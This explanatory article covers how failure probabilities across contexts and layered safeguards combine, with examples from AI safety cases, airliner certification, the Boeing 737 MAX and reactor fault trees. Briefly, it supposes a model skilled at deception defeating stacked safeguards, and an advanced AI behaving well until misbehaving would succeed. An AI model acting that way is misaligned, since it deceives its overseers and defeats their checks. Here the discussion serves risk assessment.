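# Combining probabilities of safety in separate contexts into one probability for a whole system

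## How failure probabilities for separate contexts combine

A safety assessment of a complicated system usually produces many probabilities. Engineers estimate how often a valve sticks and how often a backup pump fails to start, then work out how often the whole plant will come to harm. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers face the same task. They test a model on medical questions, computer code, and requests from people who want help with a crime, and each test gives a probability of failure. The people who decide whether to release the model need a single estimate that covers all of its uses.

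Elementary probability theory gives the rules for combining the separate probabilities into one. George Boole gave the essential limits on the combined probability in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935. Combining the probabilities is difficult in practice because the result also depends on whether the failures tend to happen together, which assessors often have not measured.

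### Contexts, failures and amounts of use

A context is a kind of situation in which people use a system, such as a type of task or user, a kind of road, or a phase of flight. A failure is any event the assessor decides to count as harmful, and that decision usually has to take the context into account. Workshop participants agreed on this point, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). One of their examples is that a robot spilling water does less harm in a laboratory than in the house of someone who needs assistance.

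A failure probability also has to be given for a specific amount of use. A payment system with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per payment has about a 1% chance of failing in a month if it makes 10,000 payments a month. Assessors call the amount of use in a context its exposure, and they call the context's share of all use its exposure weight.

### Three claims about a whole deployment

Suppose a company uses one AI system for three jobs, with these invented figures for a month:

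| Context | Uses | Failure probability per use | Expected failures | Cost per failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 900,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 900 | $1 | $900 |
| Code | 90,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 | $100 | $900 |
| Payments | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

At least three different statements about the whole system follow from this table, and people often slide from one to another.

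The probability of at least one failure anywhere is practically 100%, because the company should expect about 900 bad emails. The average failure rate over all use is about 1 in 1,100, calculated by multiplying each context's failure probability by its exposure weight and adding the results. Expected harm is $11,800, and payments account for 85% of that, even though there will most likely be no payment failure this month.

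Improving the system also changes the three figures by different amounts. If the developer halves the error rate on emails, the average failure rate falls by almost half, expected harm falls by less than 4%, and the probability of at least one failure does not change. The claim "we made the system twice as safe" could therefore be about right for the average failure rate but would greatly overstate the reduction in expected harm.

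For catastrophic failures, people usually care about the probability that at least one occurs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses how a developer might word such a claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The absolute claim is "Deployed system does not pose any cyber-risk". The probabilistic claim gives an upper bound on the probability that cyber misuse causes more than a given loss in dollars or lives. The absolute claim is stronger, but the developer may have less confidence in the argument for it. The probabilistic claim also has the advantage of setting a severity threshold, so a bad email does not count as a failure.

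### Any failure, and failure of everything

The claim that a system is safe in every context is a conjunction of separate claims, such as that it is safe on medical questions and that it is safe on code. A conjunction is never more probable than its least probable part. The negation of the claim, that the system fails in at least one context, is a disjunction, which is at least as probable as its most probable part. One can therefore find the probability that the system is safe in every context by calculating the probability of any failure and subtracting it from 1.

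With layered safeguards, by contrast, the system's failure is a conjunction of individual failures. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, puts a filter on its answers and has staff review suspicious conversations. If any one of these is enough to stop the harm, then harm gets through only when the training, the filter and the reviewers all fail.

Engineers call a system a series system if it fails when any component fails, and a parallel system if it fails only when every component does. TU Delft's *System Reliability*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, illustrates both with flood defences. The segments of a single dike ring form a series system, because water can enter through any of them. A second dike ring built inside the first makes the pair a parallel system.

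For any conjunction there is an exact formula, the chain rule. Write F₁, F₂, F₃ for the failures of three safeguards, and P(F₂ | F₁) for the probability that the second fails given that the first has failed. Then:

P(all three fail) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁ and F₂)

Suppose the first safeguard fails 10% of the time. When it fails, the second fails half the time, perhaps because whatever causes the first to fail tends to make the second fail too. When both have failed, the third fails 80% of the time. The probability that all three fail is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%.

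The chain rule is hard to use because it requires conditional probabilities. Testing the filter on its own gives P(F₂). To estimate P(F₂ | F₁), the developer has to test the filter only on cases where the training failed, and there may be few of them.

Independence removes the need. Two events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other, so that P(F₂ | F₁) is simply P(F₂). The chain rule then shrinks to plain multiplication. For n safeguards with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

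P(all fail) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For n contexts, the same reasoning applied to the successes gives:

P(any fails) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

These formulas are convenient, and all of their convenience comes from the assumption.

### Limits that need no independence

Even with no knowledge at all of how failures hang together, the separate probabilities confine the combined one to a range:

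max p ≤ P(any fails) ≤ min(1, sum of p)

max(0, sum of p − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min p

Here "max p" and "min p" mean the largest and smallest of the separate probabilities. The upper limit on "any fails" is the union bound. For two events, it follows from P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), because the subtracted term can't be negative. The lower limit on "all fail" comes from applying the same bound to the successes. The chance that at least one safeguard holds is at most the sum of their separate chances of holding, and subtracting that sum from one gives the formula.

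If each of twenty contexts has a 1% chance of failure over a year, the chance of at least one failure is between 1% and 20%. It is 1% if a single defect causes all the failures, so that all twenty contexts fail in the same years. It is 20% if no two contexts ever fail in the same year. If failures are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%.

If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all three fail together is between 0 and 10%. It is zero if, for example, the third always holds when the first two fail, and 10% if all three always fail at the same time. If the failures are independent, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

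Assuming independence changes the result much more for the safeguards than for the contexts. An assessor who knows nothing about dependence between the contexts can add the probabilities and report "at most 20%" without understating the risk, provided that the twenty figures are right and the list of contexts is complete. This limit is only slightly higher than the 18.2% that independence would give. The difference nearly disappears when the probabilities are smaller. Twenty contexts at 0.1% each give at most 2%, against 1.98% under independence. For the safeguards, an assessor who multiplies the probabilities reports 0.1%, when the true figure could be a hundred times higher. Measuring each safeguard separately with more care doesn't fix this. Without knowledge of dependence, the only upper limit that holds is 10%, which is the failure probability of a single safeguard and would be the same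 without the other two.

The gap between the results for independent and perfectly correlated failures widens as safeguards are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which is enough to prevent harm if it works. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the probability is still 10%. The two results differ by a factor of a billion, although the individual failure rates are the same in both cases. Dung and Mai conclude that a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest can be more useful than a more reliable one that shares their weaknesses.

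TU Delft notes that positive dependence (a tendency to fail together) raises the failure probability of a parallel system and lowers that of a series system. People can easily miss which case applies because they use words like "layers" for both.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers of checks for AI agents, meaning language models that act through software tools or robots. One layer checks whether the agent's plan follows its instructions and rules, another whether it is cleared to act in its surroundings, and the last whether its movements are physically safe. Each layer covers a danger that the others cannot, so the system counts as safe only if all three guarantees hold. It is therefore a series system, although its layers resemble redundant safeguards. If each guarantee holds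 99% of the time, the system is safe at least 97% of the time however the failures are related, and 97.03% of the time if they are independent. Bensalem and colleagues worry that several layers may rely on the same language model, so that one error makes them fail together. Such shared failures would make the 97% minimum too pessimistic in their setting, but would make the multiplied figure far too optimistic in Dung and Mai's.

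Partial knowledge of the dependence between failures can tighten the limits. Bensalem and colleagues give a sharper lower limit on safety that adds back the probability of each pair of layers failing together, but the limit as printed can be too high. If all three layers fail together 10% of the time and never otherwise, the system is safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives "at least 100%". Adding back the probabilities for only two of the three pairs gives a valid limit, which is exactly 90% in this case.

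The union bound can be too loose to be useful. For two hundred contexts at 1% each, the sum is 200%, so the bound is capped at 100%, even though the true probability could be as low as 1%. The bound also depends on how finely the assessor divides the system's use into contexts. If limited testing can only establish that the probability of failure in each context is below 1%, dividing each of the twenty contexts into five and testing each part to the same 1% raises the bound from 20% to 100%, even though the system hasn't changed.

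Real systems mix conjunctive and disjunctive risks. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a disaster that happens if conditions C₁ and C₂ both hold, or if C₃ holds. If C₁ and C₂ each have a probability of 10%, C₃ has a probability of 1%, and all three are independent, the probability of disaster is just under 2%. If they may not be independent, the probability that C₁ and C₂ both hold could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and the probability of disaster is between 1% and 11%. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about how likely C₁ and C₂ are to hold together, which the first calculation estimated by multiplying their probabilities.

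*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) extends this reasoning from single events to whole risk models with uncertain inputs. The analyst first specifies what the evidence supports about each input separately, then uses optimisation to find and report the lowest and highest results across all relationships between the inputs that are compatible with that evidence. Independence, which Iskandar describes as a common assumption that "rarely receives scrutiny", is one of these possible relationships. In the worked example, analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave a narrower range of plausible outcomes, which made the results look more precise than the evidence justified.

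### One doubt about the whole system, or a separate doubt for each context

So far we have considered failures as events that may or may not coincide. Their probabilities may also be linked because they all reflect our ignorance of the same thing, and this kind of link matters a great deal for AI.

Suppose an assessor gives a model a 1% chance of failing in each of 100 contexts. The chance that it fails in at least one of them depends on how the failures are related, which the separate probabilities don't show. If the only risk is a 1% chance that something in training made the model unsafe in every context, the chance of at least one failure is still 1%. If the risks in each context are independent, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

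The expected number of failures is also one in both cases. With the shared doubt, there is a 1% chance of 100 failures. With separate risks, there are usually only one or two failures, if any. The average failure rate is therefore 1% either way, and expected harm is the same if each failure does the same fixed damage. But the probability of at least one failure differs by a factor of 63, which is the clearest reason to keep the three system-level claims separate.

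Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, proved the general result for repeated uses of a single system. Let q be the assessor's average estimate of the failure probability per use, taken over everything that the true value might be. Then, for t uses that are independent once the true value is fixed:

(1 − q)ᵗ ≤ P(no failure in t uses) ≤ 1 − q

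The lower end applies when the assessor is certain that the true failure probability equals q. The upper end applies when the system either never fails or always fails, and the assessor does not know which. All other cases fall in between. Treating the average as the true value is therefore cautious, and can be extremely cautious, for a system of this kind.

Uncertainty about failure probabilities can even reverse a comparison between two systems. In one of Strigini and Wright's examples, the first system almost certainly has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per use, which gives it a 90.5% chance of completing 1,000 uses without failure. The second system's average estimated failure probability is a hundred times higher, at 1 in 100, but nearly all of that comes from a small chance that it fails on almost every use. Its chance of completing 1,000 uses without failure is close to 99%.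 The second system is therefore the better choice for someone who cares only about avoiding a first catastrophe, though a regulator might find that choice hard to defend if the system did turn out to fail on almost every use.

Most cases lie between the extremes, and a formula from Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, covers a useful group of them. Let s be the probability that a piece of software contains no fault that could cause a serious failure, and f its failure probability per use if it does contain one. Then:

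P(no failure in n uses) = s + (1 − s)(1 − f)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the number of uses grows, but s stays constant. With s at 99% and f at 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failure is 99.4% over 1,000 uses and never falls below 99%, however long the software runs. The formula shows how much a figure like 99% would help, but not whether anyone can justify such a figure for a large language model.

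Engineers distinguish epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) defines uncertainty as epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory otherwise. For example, uncertainty about whether a coin is fair is epistemic, while uncertainty about the next toss of a coin known to be fair is aleatory.

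A post on the forum LessWrong, *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty*, applies the distinction to AI by correcting its author's earlier argument. The author had reasoned that if running an AI system for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has a chance of about 95%, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.95. That follows if each month has an independent 5% risk. But if the 5% reflects uncertainty about whether the system is deadly from the first day or completely safe, the risk over five years is still 5%.

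Two commenters on the post give examples that don't fit its distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. One imagines an AI whose values turn out good or bad by pure chance when it is first switched on. This uncertainty is aleatory, but the risk does not accumulate because the chance event happens only once. Another imagines a well-meaning model that goes wrong on an unknown 1% of all possible questions. Here the risk grows with every new question, even though the uncertainty is epistemic. Whether risk accumulates therefore depends on independence from one use to the next, and the two engineering terms are only a rough guide to that. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that, in machine learning more broadly, two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers want to distinguish.

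One benefit of shared doubt is that testing in one context provides evidence about all the others. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a fault that makes it fail in 1% of uses in every context. After 100 independent uses without a failure, the chance that the fault exists drops to about 0.4%, even for contexts that nobody has tested. If the risks in different contexts are independent, a clean record in one is no evidence about another. The LessWrong author cautions that an advanced AI might behave well until misbehaving would succeed, so survival so far is some evidence of safety but not strong evidence.

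When an assessor is unsure about something that affects every stacked safeguard, multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities can understate the chance that all of them fail, even if the failures look independent. In the earlier example, three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. Suppose that 10% is an average over two possibilities that the assessor thinks equally likely. If the model is poor at deception, each safeguard fails 1% of the time, and if it is good at deception, each fails 19% of the time. If the failures are independent once the model's skill is fixed, the chance that all three fail is the average of 0.01³ and 0.19³, or 0.34%. This is more than three times the 0.1% that comes from multiplying the averages.

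Strigini and Wright found the same hazard for two parallel components used repeatedly. Using average failure probabilities can guarantee a cautious answer only for systems with less than roughly a 60% chance of surviving the period, which is too low to accept where safety matters.

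## Airliner certification and the one-in-a-billion limit

Civil aviation regulators choose an acceptable accident rate for an entire aircraft, divide it among the ways its systems could cause a disaster, and hold the manufacturer to each share. This method produced the well-known limit of about one occurrence per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, for any failure that would probably destroy an airliner.

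### Where the number comes from

British regulators worked out the figure when they were certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s and writing the national rules that followed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted it in 1982 and recounts the reasoning in its current guidance to manufacturers, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused roughly 10% of these, and the rest had other causes. Systems could therefore cause at most one severe accident per ten million hours. Finally, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

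10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, together with every combination of faults that could produce it.

The last step uses the union bound to divide a limit on total probability among the individual conditions. If each of 100 conditions has a probability below 10⁻⁹ in a given hour, the probability that any of them occurs in that hour is at most 10⁻⁷, even if the conditions share causes. The original Concorde standard limited only the total, not the probability of each catastrophic condition. The regulators found that checking the sum across every hazard was onerous and somewhat impractical, so they switched to a fixed limit for each condition, which engineers could check separately.

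All three inputs are rough, and the third is hardly an estimate. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the European body that preceded today's regulator, gave the same derivation in *System Design and Analysis* and admitted that it had assumed the hundred conditions "arbitrarily".

The FAA describes a condition that meets the limit as one that nobody expects to occur in the operational life of all aircraft of a type. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. At the lower figure, the fleet flies 150 million hours, and a condition exactly at its limit would be expected to occur 0.15 times. But a hundred such conditions would together be expected to cause about 15 catastrophes, so "not expected to occur" applies to each condition separately and not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA warns that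 its figures are not accident-rate goals, and says it has kept them because the safety of airliners in service remains acceptable. Presumably most conditions are well below their limits, or there are fewer than a hundred of them.

### Severity classes

The limit of 10⁻⁹ applies only to the worst outcomes. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and allows each a different average probability per flight hour:

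| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ |
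| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The limits are approximate. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the FAA may accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit, because data on component failures are rarely precise. A separate requirement is that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, however low the calculated probability of that failure.

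These probabilities are averages over a typical flight, but for a condition tied to one phase of flight, the FAA requires the manufacturer to divide the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's length. A fault that matters only during landing and has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight therefore counts as 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which exceeds even the threefold tolerance. Averaging it over a five-hour flight would give 10⁻⁹ per hour and meet the limit, even though the hours of cruising do not make the landing any safer.

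### Too many conditions, or one in the wrong class

If an aircraft has 300 catastrophic conditions instead of 100, and each just meets its limit, the total rises to 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, three times the budget. To bring the total back within budget, the regulator would have to lower each limit to about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A manufacturer could also raise the combined limit by splitting one condition into three, each with its own limit. The FAA partly guards against this by requiring the calculation for a condition to include every combination of failures that contributes to it.

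Misclassifying a condition can do far more damage. If engineers label one catastrophic condition "hazardous", its allowance rises to 10⁻⁷, which equals the budget for all hundred conditions, so the total roughly doubles. If they label it "major", its allowance rises to 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times the entire systems budget and ten times the rate of severe accidents from all causes that the British regulators started with.

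Misclassifying a catastrophic condition as major also reduces the scrutiny it gets. A catastrophic condition normally requires a detailed safety analysis. For a major one, the FAA usually accepts a design review and a satisfactory service record if the system resembles those on other aircraft. The rule that no single failure may cause the condition no longer applies either.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

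Boeing made this kind of mistake with the 737 MAX. A new software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

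The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had classed unintended activation of MCAS as major. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it had not simulated a failure of the sensor. Such a failure also sets off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots in the crashes had to work out what the stabiliser was doing while also dealing with other warnings.

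Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their October 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. Those assumptions had made reliance on a single sensor seem acceptable. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unintended activation in a simulator, and had found the result catastrophic.

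The disaster was a conjunction of two events, MCAS activating wrongly and the pilots failing to counter it. Boeing's classification treated the second event as if it would hardly ever happen. If the malfunction occurred at the highest rate allowed for a major condition, a fleet flying 150 million hours would experience it about 1,500 times, and the pilots would have to save the aircraft each time. The two events also shared a cause, since the faulty sensor both triggered MCAS and produced warnings that made the malfunction harder to diagnose. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that an unmodified fleet would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime.

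A better number for pilot error would have been hard to find. The FAA still considers numerical estimates of crew error infeasible. The manufacturer may assume that pilots will take the required action if they can recognise the problem and the action does not overload them. In 2020, however, Congress ordered the agency to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times. The 2024 guidance tells manufacturers to consider what happens when the crew does not respond in time, and to change the task or the system if necessary.

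### Backups that may already have failed

If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out relying on one sensor. Manufacturers meet the 10⁻⁹ limit by using redundant components and multiplying their failure probabilities. In an FAA example, the main component fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per hour, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its backup has already failed unnoticed. If the two failures are independent, the probability of losing both is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

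The figure for each condition therefore usually relies on independence, unlike the sum over the 100 conditions. The manufacturer has to prove that independence, because the FAA defines a "single failure" to include any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. Engineers look for shared causes by examining equipment installed close together, outside events such as fire or a bird strike that could damage several systems, and errors in design or maintenance that could affect supposedly separate parts.

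The FAA rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September, deals mainly with failures that go unnoticed. The 10⁻⁹ limit is an average over the fleet, so a few aircraft can be at much higher risk even when the fleet meets it. Suppose a backup has a one-in-a-million chance of having failed unnoticed, and the main component fails once in 1,000 hours. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, but an aircraft flying with a broken backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe every hour.

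When a catastrophe needs only two failures and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the new rule sets two limits. The hidden failures paired with any active one may have a combined probability of at most 1 in 1,000. Once a hidden failure has occurred, the remaining probability of catastrophe must be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour. A design that only just met both limits would have a probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the overall limit, so the manufacturer must do better on at least one of them. It must also show that adding further fault tolerance is impractical. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had introduced nearly identical limits in 2020, in *CS-25 Amendment 24*.

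The 10⁻⁷ total never covered everything that can go wrong with an aircraft's equipment. The FAA exempts jammed flight controls from the probability limits because it considers numerical probabilities impractical for them. It also exempts certain evacuation equipment, because the circumstances vary too much, and engine parts that break loose. Other regulations cover these dangers, mostly through design requirements.

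### Why testing cannot confirm 10⁻⁹

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5% and solve for λ:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n hours of testing without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n per hour. A test of 3,000 hours without failure therefore supports a claim of at most 1 failure per 1,000 hours. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test would have to last 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would need 340 years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n.

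Even a fleet's entire service record is too short to show that a condition meets the limit. If the condition never occurs in 150 million hours of flying, by which time the fleet has retired, the record supports only an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, twenty times the limit.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued against relying on testing to establish very low failure probabilities. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour mission, a target ten times stricter than the airliner limit. They calculated that a tester would wait, on average, over a million years to see one failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would also be far too little evidence for a precise estimate.

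Butler and Finelli also examined whether programmers could extrapolate from the improvement as they fix faults, instead of testing the final version for so long. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first six faults. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults. Each fault is rarer than the one before and takes longer to find, so finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

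Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives only one input a day, and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testers could expect to see one failure in a little over a year. But flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second, and systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one. The exception could matter for a system that makes rare, quick decisions, if testers can also check each answer quickly.

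Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian reasoning, which starts from an assessor's beliefs and updates them on the evidence. Suppose the assessor initially treats every failure rate as equally likely. After n hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = n ÷ (n + t)

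A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing. After 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance that a fleet will complete its 150 million hours without one is about 1 in 15,000. An assessor who starts out more confident calculates a higher chance, but mostly because of that initial confidence rather than the test. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of software reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

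Airliners nevertheless depend on software for critical functions, and they have a good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this partly to regulators' prior confidence that the software has few or no serious faults. The tests add to that confidence but could not replace it.

### Software and machine learning

Regulators do not ask manufacturers to demonstrate a failure rate for software. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, and relies on development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and code. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous the process must be. DO-178, the industry standard that the FAA recognises, assigns software whose malfunction could be catastrophic to its strictest level. Developers must trace that software's requirements through to the code and show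 that their tests exercise the code's logic thoroughly.

Neither the FAA nor the standard assigns probabilities to these levels. The FAA also distinguishes an "error", such as a mistake in a requirement, from a "failure", and the probability calculations count failures. A figure of 10⁻⁹ for a computer-controlled system therefore mostly describes the chance of hardware breaking. The problem with MCAS was an error. Its software did what Boeing had specified, so measuring how often the code departed from its specification would not have revealed the danger.

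Machine learning makes this approach harder to apply. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so reviewers cannot trace each part of that behaviour to a written requirement. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning proposed "learning assurance", which extends the process to choosing data, training the network and checking that it works on new inputs. In November 2025 the agency published its first regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of aviation AI, with comments open until February 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, because approval of one version may not apply to the next.

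These proposals do not solve the testing problem that Butler and Finelli described, because the 3 ÷ n bound applies to neural networks as well as to ordinary code. A manufacturer can rely less on the network by adding a conventional monitor that takes over when the network's output looks unsafe. The probability limit then applies to the network and monitor together, and the manufacturer must show that the monitor still works in the situations where the network fails.

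## A reactor study built from fault trees and event trees

Aviation regulators start from an acceptable total and divide it among the parts. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked for the reverse, an estimate of how often nuclear power plants would have serious accidents, worked out from the failures of their pumps, valves, power supplies and staff. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took three years, involved 60 people and cost about $4 million. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call by its report number, WASH-1400.

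The accident that mattered most was a core melt. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops, and if cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and can release large amounts of radioactivity. US commercial reactors of the kind in the study had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year) without a core melt. By the 3 ÷ n rule, that record could show only that melts happen less than about once in 67 reactor-years. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts for an earlier estimate in 1957. The Commission put the chance of the worst accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

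### Event trees

An event tree begins with a starting event, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. The frequency of a path through the tree comes from the chain rule:

frequency of path = frequency of starting event × P(first branch) × P(second branch | first branch) × …

In an invented plant, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Emergency pumps must then pour in fresh water. Hours later, operators must switch the pumps to recirculate water that has collected on the floor, and they fail to do this 1 time in 1,000. If either step fails, the core melts. Sprays then wash radioactive material out of the air inside the containment building, and if the sprays fail too, a large amount of it escapes.

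To complete the tree, the analyst needs the probability that the emergency cooling fails. Whole safety systems fail too rarely to provide good records, but individual pumps and valves fail often enough for analysts to count their failures.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works backwards to its causes. Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023) set out the standard definitions in *PFL*. The system failure is the top event, and the failures at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down further, are basic events. Gates connect these events. An OR gate fails if at least one of its inputs fails, an AND gate fails only if all of them do, and a voting gate fails if at least a chosen number do.

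In the invented plant, emergency cooling fails if both pumps fail, if the valve on their shared water supply sticks shut, or if the pumps have no electricity. They lose electricity only if the grid is down and the diesel generator also fails. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, with no event to spare. This tree has three:

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability |
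|---|---|---|
| Pump A and pump B fail | 0.01 × 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Water valve sticks | – | 10⁻⁴ |
| Grid is down and diesel generator fails | 0.001 × 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The total uses the union bound as an estimate, which engineers call the rare-event approximation. It is nearly exact for failures this rare; the precise answer is 2.4998 × 10⁻⁴. The approximation is more useful in a real plant, where thousands of cut sets share components and an exact calculation is difficult.

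### From the trees to a total

The sprays use the same electricity as the pumps. Suppose they fail 1% of the time when they have power and always fail without it. Loss of power causes a fifth of the cooling failures, so when cooling has failed, the sprays fail with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 20.8%. The event tree then has five paths:

| After the pipe breaks | Result | Frequency per reactor-year |
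|---|---|---|
| Cooling and recirculation both work | No melt | About 10⁻³ |
| Cooling works, recirculation fails, sprays work | Melt, small release | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Cooling works, recirculation fails, sprays fail | Melt, large release | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Cooling fails, sprays work | Melt, small release | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Cooling fails, sprays fail | Melt, large release | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The last four paths add up to 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, or one core melt in 800,000 reactor-years. Large releases have a total frequency of 6.2 × 10⁻⁸. An analyst who used the sprays' ordinary 1% failure rate on every path would have got 1.25 × 10⁻⁸, about five times too low, because the calculation would have left out the cable that feeds both systems.

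A pipe break is only one starting event. To get the plant's total, the analyst draws a tree for each of the others, such as a power cut or a stuck relief valve, and adds the results. Rasmussen's team screened thousands of paths this way.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

The calculation for the first cut set still relies on the two pumps failing independently, because it multiplies their failure probabilities. But both pumps may come from the same factory, stand in the same room and depend on the same maintenance crew. When several components fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

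The beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in 1975, adds a single number to the calculation. Let p be the probability that one pump fails, and β the fraction of its failures whose cause also disables the other pump. Then:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If p is 1% and β is a tenth, the result is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 1.1 × 10⁻³. That is about eleven times the 10⁻⁴ we would get by assuming independence, and more than 90% of it comes from shared failures.

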